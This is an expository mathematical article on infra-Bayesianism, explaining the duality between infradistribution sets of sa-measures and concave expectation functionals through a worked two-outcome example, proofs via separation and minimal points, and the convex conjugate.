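# The duality between infradistribution sets and concave expectation functionals

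## What are the two ways of writing down a worst-case belief?

An infradistribution is a generalised probability distribution for an agent that cannot settle on one set of probabilities and therefore judges each option by the lowest expected payoff that option might have. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020 as part of Kosoy's research on AI alignment. An infradistribution can be written as a set of weighted distributions, each with a constant attached, any of which might be the right description of the world. It can also be written as a rule that takes a payoff function and returns one number, the expected payoff that the agent can count on. Appel and Kosoy proved a duality theorem showing that each form determines the other.

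An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an agent knows only that at most 25 are red. The agent has no reason to favour any possible number of red balls over another, so it has what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which it attaches no probabilities. Its belief is a set of distributions, with the probability of red anywhere from 0 to 1/4. A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red has a worst-case expectation of 0, and a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black has a worst-case expectation of 3/4. Together the two tickets pay 1 for certain, which is more than the sum of their separate worst-case expectations. Under a single probability distribution, the separate expectations would add up to exactly 1.

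### Where the idea came from

Sets of this kind are older than infra-Bayesianism. A closed and convex set of probability distributions (one that contains its own limits and all mixtures of its members) is usually called a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites Levi's 1980 work on credal probability and Walley's 1991 work on "lower previsions", another name for worst-case expectations. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* page, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions.

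*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes five months of joint work in which Vanessa Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Diffractor wrote the text and fleshed out the proof sketches. adamShimi's guide to the sequence identifies Diffractor as Alexander Appel. *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the post that contains the duality theorem, is dated 27 August 2020.

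Diffractor and Vanessa were motivated by a problem about learning. A Bayesian learner does best when one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An agent inside the world can hardly have such a hypothesis, since the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents more complex than it is. But the agent may still discover some regularity in the world. In their example, every other bit in an endless string is 0, and the remaining bits follow no pattern that the agent could compute. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the set of all distributions over bit strings that obey this rule, and the agent doesn't claim to know which of them is true.

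A set of distributions is enough for a single decision, but not when the agent must update on an observation. Suppose one distribution in the set gave the observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. If the agent conditions each in the ordinary way and rescales both to total weight 1, it forgets that the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. Appel and Kosoy therefore let the total weights stay below 1. They also found that the agent has to remember how much value each distribution had assigned to the branches that did not happen. Otherwise, its choices after the observation can contradict the plan it rightly thought best beforehand.

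A small case produces both additions at once. There are three outcomes, x, y and z, and the agent holds two candidate distributions. One gives x and y probability 1/2 each; the other gives x probability 3/4 and z probability 1/4. Now the agent learns that z did not happen, and z would have paid 1. The first candidate loses nothing. The second keeps a weight of 3/4 on x, and its missing quarter becomes a constant of 1/4, the value that this candidate had expected from z whatever the payoffs at x and y. What remains is a pair of objects on the two points x and y:

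P = ((1/2, 1/2), 0) and Q = ((3/4, 0), 1/4).

In each, the inner bracket lists the weights on x and y, and the last number is the constant.

### The set

The 2020 theory assumes that the space of outcomes, X, is a compact metric space, which is a set with a distance between its points in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. The interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, is compact, but the real line is not, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, ... converges. Every finite set with a distance is compact, including {x, y}.

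A payoff function f gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. It has to be continuous, which roughly means that nearby outcomes get similar payoffs. If the only outcomes are two separate points x and y, every function is continuous, so f can be any pair of numbers (f(x), f(y)) from 0 to 1, and the set of all payoff functions is a square with sides of length 1.

A measure assigns nonnegative weight to regions of X, and a probability distribution is a measure whose total weight is 1. A signed measure can also assign negative weight. We write m(f) for the integral of f against m, which adds up the payoff at each point multiplied by the weight there. If X has just two points, x and y, with weights m₁ and m₂, then m(f) = m₁f(x) + m₂f(y).

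An a-measure, short for "affine measure", is a pair (m, b), where m is an ordinary non-negative measure and b is a number that is at least 0. It values a payoff function f at m(f) + b. Aryal and colleagues write it as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, the scale λ is the total weight of the measure part, and the offset b is the constant. P has scale 1 and offset 0, so it is an ordinary probability distribution. Q has scale 3/4 and offset 1/4. Each is a flat sheet over the square of payoff functions, with height b at the corner where both payoffs are 0 and slopes equal to the weights in its measure part.

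An sa-measure (the "s" is for "signed") relaxes this. Its measure part may have negative weight in places, provided that b is at least as large as the total negative weight. For a given signed measure, the value is lowest when the payoff function is 1 where the weight is negative and 0 where it is positive, or as close to that as continuity permits. This lowest value is b minus the total negative weight, so the sa-measures are exactly the pairs that give every payoff function between 0 and 1 a value of at least 0. The pair ((1/2, −1/4), 1/4) is an sa-measure, since its lowest value, at f = (0, 1), is −1/4 + 1/4 = 0. With an offset of 1/8 it would not be. In the introduction to their sequence, Diffractor and Vanessa compare negative measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results. Here, negative measures are used to define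 precisely when two different-looking sets represent the same belief.

Given a set B of such pairs, the expectation of f is the smallest value that any member assigns to it:

E_B(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in B }.

The "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which for a finite set is the minimum. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst member. No opponent need actually exist, and without one the agent will do better than its guaranteed value.

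For the set consisting of P and Q the formula becomes

h(f) = min( (f(x) + f(y))/2 , 3f(x)/4 + 1/4 ).

| Payoffs (f(x), f(y)) | Value under P | Value under Q | h(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |

An agent choosing between a bet on y, with payoffs (0, 1), and a bet on x, with payoffs (1, 0), will take the bet on x, because its worst-case expected value is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for the bet on y. If the agent thought P and Q were equally likely, it would average them and value the bet on y at 3/8. Under Knightian uncertainty, it has no weights for computing an average. Adding mixtures of P and Q to the set would not change the worst-case values, because the expected value under a mixture always lies between the values under P and Q. The full infradistribution set behind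 this example contains those mixtures, along with many other elements that also leave every minimum unchanged.

### The functional

The other way to write down the belief is to keep only h, without the set. A functional is a function that takes functions as inputs, and h is one because it takes a payoff function and returns a number. Over the square of payoff functions, the graph of h is a roof made of two flat sheets, one given by P and the other by Q. The sheets meet along the line f(y) = (1 + f(x))/2, which runs from (0, 1/2) to (1, 1). Q gives the lower value above that line, where the payoff at y is relatively high, and P gives the lower value below it.

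This roof is concave: the straight line between any two points on it never passes above it. In symbols, for any p between 0 and 1,

h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(f′).

The table already contains an example of concavity. The payoffs (1/2, 1/2) are the even mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose values are 1/4 and 1/2. Those values average 3/8, but h gives the mixture 1/2. The difference is the gain from hedging. The two bets have different worst cases, Q for the bet on y and P for the bet on x, but when the agent holds half of each bet, a single member of the set has to serve as the worst case for both halves.

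The roof is also monotone, meaning it never slopes down as payoffs increase. If f's payoff is at least as high as f′'s at every outcome, then h(f) is at least h(f′), because neither P nor Q has a negative weight.

The functional is also Lipschitz, which limits how steep its graph can be. This means there is a fixed number L such that changing f by at most d everywhere changes the value by at most L·d. Here L = 1 is enough, because changing both payoffs by at most d changes the value under P by at most d and the value under Q by at most 3d/4. No smaller L works, because when both payoffs equal c, the value is exactly c.

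The first two rows of the table show that a payoff function that is 0 everywhere has value 0, and one that is 1 everywhere has value 1. These values fix the functional's scale. Appel and Kosoy call a functional with these two values normalised, a condition analogous to a probability distribution having total weight 1. The example is normalised even though Q's weights sum to only 3/4. When f is 1 everywhere, Q's offset adds the missing 1/4. When f is 0 everywhere, the minimum comes from P, whose offset is 0.

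### The familiar case of one distribution

Ordinary probability theory already has two descriptions of the same belief, a probability distribution and an expectation functional. A distribution μ gives each payoff function f an expectation μ(f), and the resulting functional is linear, monotone and normalised. Linearity turns the concavity inequality into an equality, so the expectation of a mixture is the mixture of the expectations. Conversely, any linear, monotone, normalised functional determines a distribution. On a space with two points x and y, its value at (1, 0) is the probability of x, and its value at (0, 1) is the probability of y. Monotonicity keeps both from being negative, normalisation makes them sum to 1, and linearity then fixes every other expectation. On a general compact metric space, the probabilities of single points are no longer enough to recover the distribution, but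 by the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem each such functional still comes from exactly one probability distribution.

For an infradistribution, the expectation functional h is concave but need not be linear, so we can no longer read probabilities directly from its values. In the example, h is 1/2 at (1, 0) and 1/4 at (0, 1). These values sum to 3/4, so they don't form a probability distribution. Using them as weights would give (1/2, 1/2) a value of 3/8, but h gives it 1/2.

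An ordinary credal set would not work either. The worst-case expectations of the two plain distributions (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4), with no offsets, agree with h on all five rows of the table. But for the payoffs (0, 1/2), which are half of the bet on y, the credal set gives 1/8, half of what it gave for the full bet. P and Q both give 1/4, so their worst case is the same as for the full bet. That worst case was Q, whose 1/4 is already guaranteed and so cannot be reduced by a smaller payoff at y.

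## When do two different sets give the same expectations?

More than one set gives the functional h of the example. The two-element set {P, Q} gives it, and so does the segment of all mixtures of P and Q. Adding a further pair, R = ((0, 1/2), 1/2), to either set doesn't change any value of h. To make each functional determine one set, Appel and Kosoy chose the largest set that gives it. To find that set, they needed to know every pair that can be added to a set without lowering any expectation.

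R could arise in the same way as P and Q if the agent, before learning that z did not happen, also held a candidate distribution that gave y and z probability 1/2 each. The update keeps the weight of 1/2 on y and turns the weight of 1/2 on z into an offset of 1/2, because z would have paid 1. The candidate behind P differs only in putting that second half on x instead of z. Since no outcome can pay more than 1, Murphy never does better with R than with P.

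Below, M stands for a pair (m, b) and M(f) for m(f) + b, so the expectation E_B(f) is the infimum of M(f) over all M in B.

### Enlarging a set without changing its expectations

Adding limits to a set doesn't change its expectations, though an infimum may become a minimum. In the weak topology, which Appel and Kosoy use for measures, a sequence m₁, m₂, ... converges to m when mₙ(g) converges to m(g) for every continuous function g. If the offsets also converge, the values Mₙ(f) converge to M(f), so M(f) cannot be below the infimum over the sequence. For example, the set of pairs ((0, 0), b) with b > 0 has expectation 0 for every f, but no pair in the set has the value 0. Adding the limit ((0, 0), 0) makes 0 the minimum.

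Adding mixtures of a set's elements doesn't change its expectations either, as we saw with P and Q. So we can replace a set with its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it.

The remaining way to enlarge a set is to add an sa-measure S to a pair M that already belongs to it. Since S(f) is never negative,

(M + S)(f) = M(f) + S(f) ≥ M(f),

and the new pair cannot lower the minimum for any f. This is how R relates to P:

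R = P + ((−1/2, 0), 1/2).

The added pair is an sa-measure, because its offset of 1/2 is large enough to cancel its negative weight of 1/2. Adding it to P replaces the weight that P puts on x with a guaranteed 1/2, as if the payoff at x were always 1. R's value therefore exceeds P's by (1 − f(x))/2, which is at least 0 when f(x) is at most 1.

P and R are a-measures, so neither has negative weight anywhere, but R − P has negative weight at x. Adding a-measures to P therefore can't produce R. This is why Appel and Kosoy need signed measures, even though the pairs that determine the minimum in this example have no negative weight.

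Q fails this test. The difference Q − P is ((1/4, −1/2), 1/4), which is not an sa-measure because its offset, 1/4, is smaller than the size of its negative weight, 1/2. At the bet on y, f = (0, 1), Q has value 1/4, P has value 1/2 and R has value 1. Every mixture of P and R has value at least 1/2 at that bet, and adding an sa-measure cannot lower it, so none of these equals Q. Deleting Q would raise the worst-case value of the bet from 1/4 to 1/2.

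On a two-point space, every sa-measure is a sum of nonnegative multiples of four pairs: ((1, 0), 0), ((0, 1), 0), ((−1, 0), 1) and ((0, −1), 1). Adding a multiple of one of the first two puts more weight on a point, which cannot lower the value because payoffs are at least 0. Adding a multiple of one of the last two removes weight from a point and adds the same amount to the offset, which cannot lower the value because payoffs are at most 1.

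### Why no other additions are always safe

If a pair (m, b) can be added to any member of any set without changing the set's expectations, then its value m(f) + b must be nonnegative at every payoff function f. The sa-measures are the only pairs with this property. Proving this on an infinite space requires showing that continuous payoff functions can bring m(f) as close as we like to −N, where N is the total negative weight of m.

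The function that equals 1 on the negative region and 0 elsewhere would give exactly −N, but it usually isn't continuous. Suppose X is the interval from 0 to 1, and m spreads weight −1/2 evenly over the left half and +1/2 evenly over the right half. A function that equals 1 on the left half and then falls in a straight line to 0 over a distance w gives m(f) = −1/2 + w/2. This approaches −1/2 as w shrinks, but no continuous function with values between 0 and 1 reaches it.

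The same idea works for any signed measure m on a compact metric space. For any ε > 0, the negative region has a compact subset C that carries all but ε of the negative weight N. There is also an open set U around C such that the positive and negative weights in U outside C add up to at most ε. A continuous function f with values in [0, 1] can equal 1 on C and 0 outside U, so m(f) is at most −N + 2ε. If b were smaller than N, a small enough ε would give m(f) + b < 0, so only sa-measures are always safe to add.

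This also shows that the sa-measures form a closed convex cone, meaning that sums, nonnegative multiples and limits of sa-measures are again sa-measures. The sa-measures are the pairs that satisfy every condition M(f) ≥ 0, and all three operations preserve each condition.

### Completing the set upwards

Write K for the cone of all sa-measures. The upper completion of a set B is

B + K = { M + S : M in B, S in K },

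and B is upper-complete if it already equals this set. The upper completion of {P} contains R but not Q. If B is convex, so is its upper completion.

It is less obvious whether the upper completion of a closed set is closed, because the sum of two closed sets need not be closed. In the plane, the region on or above the curve y = 1/x for positive x is closed, and so is the horizontal axis. Adding every point of the axis to every point of the region gives all points with y > 0, which leaves out the boundary line y = 0. This happens because points in the two sets can go to infinity in opposite directions while their sums converge to a point on that line.

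Sa-measures cannot cancel one another in this way. The offset of an sa-measure is its value at the constant function 0. Its positive weight is at most its value at the constant function 1, because the offset is at least as large as the negative weight. If M = M′ + S, where M′ and S are both sa-measures, neither has a larger value than M at either constant. The values of M at 0 and 1 therefore limit the offsets and weights of both parts.

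Suppose B is a closed set of sa-measures and a sequence in B + K converges. Its values at 0 and 1 stay bounded, so the parts from B and from K do too. Bounded closed sets of signed measures are compact in the weak topology, so we can pass to a subsequence along which both parts converge. One limit lies in B and the other in K, and their sum is the limit of the original sequence. When the underlying space is infinite, a set of measures can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed in the weak topology, but the Krein–Šmulian theorem rules this out for convex sets.

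### A payoff function for every point left out

Appel and Kosoy show in Proposition 2 that if B is nonempty, closed and convex, its upper completion B + K contains every pair that can be added to B without lowering any expectation. Equivalently, any pair M₀ outside B + K has a value lower than E_B(f) for some payoff function f.

The proof starts by applying the Hahn–Banach separation theorem to the closed convex set B + K and the point M₀ outside it. The theorem gives a continuous linear functional φ, a map from pairs (m, b) to numbers, such that φ(M₀) is strictly less than the infimum of φ over B + K. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the point from the set. But an arbitrary linear functional need not be an expectation, so the proof still has to turn φ into a payoff function.

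For φ(M₀) to lie below the infimum of φ over B + K, φ must be a positive functional, meaning it is nonnegative on every sa-measure. If φ(S) < 0 for some S in K, then adding ever larger multiples of S to any M in B gives pairs in B + K on which φ decreases without limit. The infimum would then be −∞, and φ(M₀) could not lie below it.

In the example, the weight at y is 1/2 for P and 0 for Q, so as a functional it separates the two pairs. But it cannot separate Q from the upper completion of {P}, because adding multiples of ((0, −1), 1) to P can make the weight at y arbitrarily negative. The value of the bet on y does separate them, since it is 1/4 for Q and at least 1/2 throughout the upper completion of {P}.

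*Every positive functional comes from a payoff function.* This is Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1. It says that any positive functional φ has the form

φ(m, b) = c·(m(f) + b),

where c is at least 0 and f is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1. To recover f, write δₓ for the measure that puts weight 1 on the point x, and let c = φ(0, 1), where the 0 is the measure with no weight anywhere. Since (δₓ, 0) and (−δₓ, 1) are both sa-measures, φ is nonnegative on each. Their sum is (0, 1), so φ(δₓ, 0) lies between 0 and c.

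If c is positive, let f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c, which lies between 0 and 1. When points xₙ converge to x, the point masses at xₙ converge weakly to δₓ, so f(xₙ) converges to f(x) because φ is continuous. So f is a valid payoff function. By linearity, the formula holds for every signed measure that puts all its weight on finitely many points. Any other signed measure is the limit, as n grows, of the measures we get by cutting X into pieces of diameter at most 1/n and moving the weight of each piece to one point inside it. Both sides of the formula are continuous, so they agree in the limit. If c is 0, then φ is zero everywhere by the same argument.

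The functional that separated M₀ from B + K cannot be zero everywhere, because its value at M₀ is strictly lower than its infimum over B + K. So c is positive. Dividing by c gives a payoff function f with M₀(f) < E_B(f), which proves Proposition 2. Therefore, two different closed, convex and upper-complete sets never have the same expectations. At least one of them contains a point outside the other, and for some f the value at that point is lower than the other set's expectation.

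Appel and Kosoy called their first three theorems fairly elementary and expected that someone had already proved them in greater generality. Much of the general theory exists. *Set optimization* (Hamel, Heyde and colleagues, 2014) starts from any convex cone C in a vector space and treats two sets as equivalent when adding C to each gives the same result. Each class of equivalent sets then has one representative that is unchanged by adding C. *Set-valued convex compositions* (2023) gives the separation result that a closed, convex set unchanged by adding C is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each nonzero functional that is nonnegative on C. The choice of K as the cone is particular to infradistributions. For K, those functionals are exactly the positive multiples of expectations of payoff functions.

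### Why the weak topology is needed

Hahn–Banach produces a functional that is continuous in the topology we choose for the measures. The proof of Theorem 1 relied on the weak topology for the convergence of δ at xₙ to δₓ. Under total variation distance, two measures are close only if they give nearly the same weight to every region, so the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on stay a fixed distance from the point mass at 1.

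Let B be the set of all finite or countable mixtures of the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, with offset 0. The function that is 0 at the point 1 and 1 everywhere else has expectation 1 for every member of B and at least 1 for every pair in the upper completion B + K, but expectation 0 for the point mass at 1. This expectation is continuous in total variation, so the point mass at 1 lies outside the total variation closure of B + K. But the function jumps at 1, so it isn't an allowed payoff function. No allowed function can separate the point mass at 1 from B + K, because the value of a continuous f at 1 is the limit of its values at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Under total variation, two different closed, convex and upper-complete sets would therefore have the same expectations. In the weak topology, the point mass at 1 is a limit of members of B, so the closure of B + K already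 contains it.

Appel and Kosoy at first used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which measures how much weight has to move and how far. A reader pointed out that the expectation of the payoff function x^(1/3) on the interval from 0 to 1 is not continuous under this metric. For a small ε, put weight ε^(−1/3) on the point ε and the opposite weight on 0. The distance of this signed measure from zero is ε^(−1/3) times ε, or ε^(2/3), which shrinks to 0 with ε, but the integral of the cube root remains 1. This sequence could not occur among sa-measures with convergent offsets, because the offset would have to grow with the negative weight. But Hahn–Banach applies to the whole vector space of signed measures and offsets, where the discontinuity remains. Appel and Kosoy have since replaced the metric with the weak topology.

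### Minimal points

The canonical set is very large, and most of it does not affect any minimum. We say that M lies above M′ if M = M′ + S for some sa-measure S. A minimal point of a set B is a member that lies above no other member. In the segment from P to Q, every point is minimal because any two points differ by a multiple of Q − P, and neither Q − P nor P − Q is an sa-measure. Adding R to the set adds no minimal point, because R lies above P.

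By Theorem 2, every point of a nonempty closed set B of sa-measures is either minimal or lies above a minimal point. Appel and Kosoy prove this by taking a point M of B and considering the points of B at or below M. These form a compact set because their offsets and weights are bounded. For a chain of ever lower points, the corresponding compact sets are nested, so they share a point, which lies at or below every point of the chain. Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, then guarantees a minimal point.

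A shorter argument shows, without Zorn's lemma, that every M in B has a minimal point of B at or below it. The value of a pair at the constant function 1/2 is the average of its values at 0 and 1. For an sa-measure, both of those are nonnegative, and they are both 0 only if the offset and all the weights are 0, so every nonzero sa-measure has a strictly positive value at 1/2. Among the members of B at or below M, choose one whose value at 1/2 is smallest, which is possible because this set is compact. If another member of B lay below the chosen one, the two would differ by a nonzero sa-measure, so the lower one would have a smaller value at 1/2, contradicting the choice.

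Since every member of B has a value at least as high as some minimal point's, the infimum over the minimal points equals the infimum over all of B. The minimal points also determine the upper completion, because adding K to them gives all of B + K. Completing B upwards leaves its minimal points unchanged. So two nonempty closed convex sets of sa-measures have the same expectations exactly when they have the same upper completion, or equivalently the same minimal points. Only Theorem 3 requires separation. It shows that if the minimal points differ, some payoff function has different expectations under the two sets.

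Comparing minimal points shows whether two sets give the same expectations only if both sets are convex, meaning that they include all mixtures of their points. For example, {P, Q} and the segment between P and Q give the same expectations, but {P, Q} has only two minimal points and the segment has infinitely many.

For computation, it is better to leave the mixtures out again. In their program for problems with finitely many outcomes, Aryal and colleagues store only the extremal minimal points, which are the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points. They are like the corners of a polygon. For the segment from P to Q, the program would need to store only P and Q. Some beliefs have infinitely many extremal minimal points. With three outcomes, for example, a credal set can be a disc, and every point on its edge is extremal.

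The stored points are also enough when the agent updates. Aryal and colleagues note that the update before rescaling is linear, so it creates no new corners. If one pair has at least as high a value as another at every payoff function before this update, it still does afterwards. This is because the updated pair's value at f equals the old pair's value at a function that agrees with f on the outcomes still possible and has the fixed payoffs on those ruled out.

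An update can, however, make a stored point redundant. Before the agent learns that z did not happen, the program needs the candidate that gives y and z probability 1/2 each. A bet that pays 1 at x and y and nothing at z has expected value 1/2 under this candidate, but 1 and 3/4 under the candidates that become P and Q. Once the update rules out z and fixes its payoff at 1, this candidate becomes R, and the program can delete it.

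## How is the set recovered from the functional?

No two closed, convex and upper-complete sets have the same expectation functional, so the functional determines the set. The separation argument that proves this also gives a way to find the set.

Let H be a nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set of sa-measures, and let h be its expectation functional. Every M in H satisfies M(f) ≥ h(f) for all payoff functions f, because h(f) is the infimum of those values. Any pair outside H has a value below h(f) for at least one f, by Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 2. So

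H = { M : M(f) ≥ h(f) for every payoff function f }.

If M is the pair (m, b), the condition M(f) ≥ h(f) is the same as b ≥ h(f) − m(f). A pair therefore belongs to H exactly when its offset is at least

c(m) = sup { h(f) − m(f) : f a payoff function },

where "sup" is the least upper bound. The number c(m) is the smallest offset that keeps the value of m at or above h everywhere. To recover H, we compute c(m) for each signed measure m and take every offset from c(m) upwards.

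This proves one direction of the duality, that if we start with a set, compute its functional and apply the formula, we get the same set back. The argument uses only the four properties of H named above, so it doesn't require H to be normalised or its minimal points to satisfy any further condition.

The formula for c(m) turns any functional into a set, but the worst-case expectations of that set may differ from the original functional. This can happen even on a space with a single outcome. A payoff function is then one number t from 0 to 1, and a pair (s, b) gives it the value st + b, so each pair is a straight line. Suppose h(t) = t². Every line in the recovered set lies on or above t² at t = 0 and t = 1, so it lies on or above t everywhere in between. The set also contains the line t, so its worst case is t, which is larger than t² except at the two ends. No other set of pairs has t² as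 its worst-case expectation either.

### The theorem in both directions

Appel and Kosoy define an infradistribution set as a nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set of sa-measures whose minimal points are a-measures and whose expectation functional h is uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Uniform continuity means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that changing a function f by less than δ everywhere changes h(f) by less than ε. Every Lipschitz functional is uniformly continuous, but the converse is false. The infradistribution is called bounded if there is also an upper limit on the scale of the minimal points.

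Their Theorem 4 goes from sets to functionals. If H is an infradistribution set, then its expectation functional h is concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous on the payoff functions with values in [0, 1]. If H is bounded, h is Lipschitz. h is −∞ at any continuous function with a value outside [0, 1].

Theorem 5 goes from functionals to sets. If h has the properties listed in Theorem 4, then

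H = { (m, b) : b ≥ (h′)*(m) }

is an infradistribution set, and it is bounded if h is Lipschitz. Here h′(f) = −h(−f), and the star stands for the convex conjugate. The theorem also covers both round trips: going from a set to its functional and back returns the same set, and going from a functional to its set and back returns the same functional. Another name for the convex conjugate is the Legendre–Fenchel transform, so Appel and Kosoy call the correspondence LF-duality.

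The expression (h′)*(m) is just c(m) in the standard notation of convex analysis.

### The convex conjugate

The highest line of slope s that stays on or below the curve φ(x) = x² touches it at x = s/2 and crosses the vertical axis at −s²/4. The convex conjugate φ* gives the depth of that crossing below the origin for each slope, so φ*(s) = s²/4.

For any function φ of one variable, the line sx − a lies on or below φ when a ≥ sx − φ(x) for every x. The smallest such a is

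φ*(s) = sup { sx − φ(x) : x a real number }.

*Convex Optimization Notes* describes the line sx − φ*(s) as the tightest affine lower bound with slope s. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant.

We can recover φ from these lines by taking the highest one at each x. This amounts to applying the conjugate a second time, which gives the biconjugate

φ**(x) = sup { sx − φ*(s) : s a slope }.

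For φ(x) = x², the highest of the lines sx − s²/4 at a given x is the one with s = 2x, and its height there is x². In general, φ** is the supremum of all affine functions that lie on or below φ. If φ is not convex, φ** can be smaller than φ, because a line that lies on or below φ everywhere cannot touch the graph where it bulges upwards.

An expectation functional is concave, so the affine functions that matter lie above it. Appel and Kosoy use h′ to bring it into the convex setting. The graph of h′ is the graph of h after a half turn about the origin, which sends the point (f, h(f)) to (−f, −h(f)). The half turn keeps slopes the same and reverses the sign of every constant. An affine function m(f) + b on or above h becomes m(f) − b on or below h′, so the smallest possible b is the conjugate of h′ at m. In symbols,

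(h′)*(m) = sup over g of [ m(g) − h′(g) ] = sup over f of [ h(f) − m(f) ] = c(m),

where the second step substitutes g = −f.

The functional h(t) = 2t − t² on a single outcome illustrates the recovery for a curved infradistribution. For a slope s between 0 and 2, the gap 2t − t² − st is largest at t = 1 − s/2, where it equals (1 − s/2)². This is the smallest offset that keeps a line of slope s from falling below h. It is 1 for the horizontal line, 1/4 for slope 1, and 0 for slope 2. At t = 1/2, the line of slope 1 has height 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which equals h(1/2), and every other line in the set is at least as high there. The set therefore has a curve of minimal points, one for each slope from 0 to 2, and each gives the worst case at one value of t.

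### Recovering the set in the example

The earlier example has two outcomes, x and y, and the functional

h(f) = min( (f(x) + f(y))/2 , 3f(x)/4 + 1/4 ).

Suppose we know only h, and want to find the set. For a measure with weights m₁ on x and m₂ on y, we need the largest value of h(f) − m₁f(x) − m₂f(y) over the square of payoff functions. The graph of h has two flat sheets that meet along the line from (0, 1/2) to (1, 1), so this difference is linear on each of the two pieces into which that line divides the square. A linear function on a polygon is largest at one of the corners. The two pieces together have five corners, namely the four corners of the square and the point (0, 1/2). So the least offset is the largest of five numbers:

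c(m) = max( 0, 1/2 − m₁, 1/4 − m₂, 1/4 − m₂/2, 1 − m₁ − m₂ ).

The table gives the five numbers for several measures.

| Weights (m₁, m₂) | f = (0, 0) | f = (1, 0) | f = (0, 1) | f = (0, 1/2) | f = (1, 1) | Least offset c(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3/4, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (5/8, 1/4) | 0 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (0, 1/2) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
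| (3/4, 1/4) | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |

The first two rows return P and Q with their original offsets of 0 and 1/4. The weights (5/8, 1/4) are halfway between those of P and Q, and their least offset, 1/8, is halfway between the two offsets. So the formula also returns the midpoint of P and Q, although the functional was defined as the minimum of P and Q alone. The gap of 1/8 occurs everywhere on the line segment from (0, 1/2) to (1, 1), because P, Q and their midpoint have the same value there.

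For the weights (0, 1/2), the least offset is 1/2, which gives R = ((0, 1/2), 1/2). We found R earlier by adding an sa-measure to P.

The last row is for the distribution (3/4, 1/4), from the credal set we compared with h earlier. With offset 0, it passes the test at all four corners of the square but fails at (0, 1/2), so it is in the recovered set only when its offset is at least 1/8.

### Points and planes

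In this example we can draw both forms of the belief in three dimensions. One space has coordinates (f(x), f(y), value) and contains the roof-shaped graph of h. The other has coordinates (m₁, m₂, offset) and contains the set H.

A point (m, b) in the second space corresponds to a plane in the first, the graph of m(f) + b. The point belongs to H exactly when this plane lies on or above the roof. Conversely, a point (f, t) in the first space corresponds to the plane b = t − m(f) in the second. To build H, we set t = h(f), draw the plane b = h(f) − m(f) for every payoff function f, and keep the region on or above all of them.

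Five planes are enough here, one for each column of test values in the table. The five corners of the roof become the five faces of H, and its two sheets become the two corners of H, P and Q. The fold between the sheets becomes the edge from P to Q. With more outcomes, the same construction works in more dimensions. On an infinite space, the planes become hyperplanes, the graphs of affine functions on an infinite-dimensional space.

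If a pair has b = c(m), its offset cannot be any smaller, because its plane would then cut into the roof. On a finite space, the plane touches the roof somewhere. The pair still need not be a minimal point of H, because a point is minimal only if no other plane fits between its plane and the roof. R has the smallest possible offset for the weights (0, 1/2), but it lies above P. Tilting R's plane and lowering part of it gives P's plane, which lies between R's plane and the roof at every payoff function.

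R's plane touches the roof only at payoff functions with f(x) = 1, which lie on the edge of the square. The reason is that a pair M in H is minimal if its plane touches the roof at a payoff function f whose values all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Such an f is a mixture of the constant 1/2, with some positive weight, and another payoff function. A nonzero sa-measure has a positive value at 1/2 and a nonnegative value at the other function, so its value at f is positive. If M were another member M′ of H plus a nonzero sa-measure, the value of M′ at f would be below M(f) = h(f), so M′ could not belong to H.

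The converse fails. For h(t) = 2t − t² on a single outcome, the line 2t touches the curve only at t = 0, but the pair (2, 0) is still minimal. Any other line between 2t and the curve would also pass through the origin with a smaller slope, so it would lie below the curve for small t > 0.

On an infinite space, a hyperplane with the smallest possible offset may not touch the graph. Suppose h(f) is the expectation of f under a probability distribution μ. Then c(m) is the supremum of μ(f) − m(f), which is the total weight by which μ exceeds m in the regions where μ is larger. If m is also a probability distribution, this is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let μ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let m be uniform on the right half. Then m − μ is the signed measure from the earlier example, with weight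 −1/2 on the left half and +1/2 on the right. The least offset is 1/2, but as before, no continuous payoff function f makes μ(f) − m(f) equal 1/2. So the hyperplane of the pair (m, 1/2) gets arbitrarily close to the graph of h without touching it.

### From a functional to a set and back

We still have to show that the worst case over the recovered set is h. Every pair in the set has a value of at least h(f) at every f, so the infimum over the set is at least h(f). To prove equality, we need to show that for each f the set contains pairs whose values at f are arbitrarily close to h(f).

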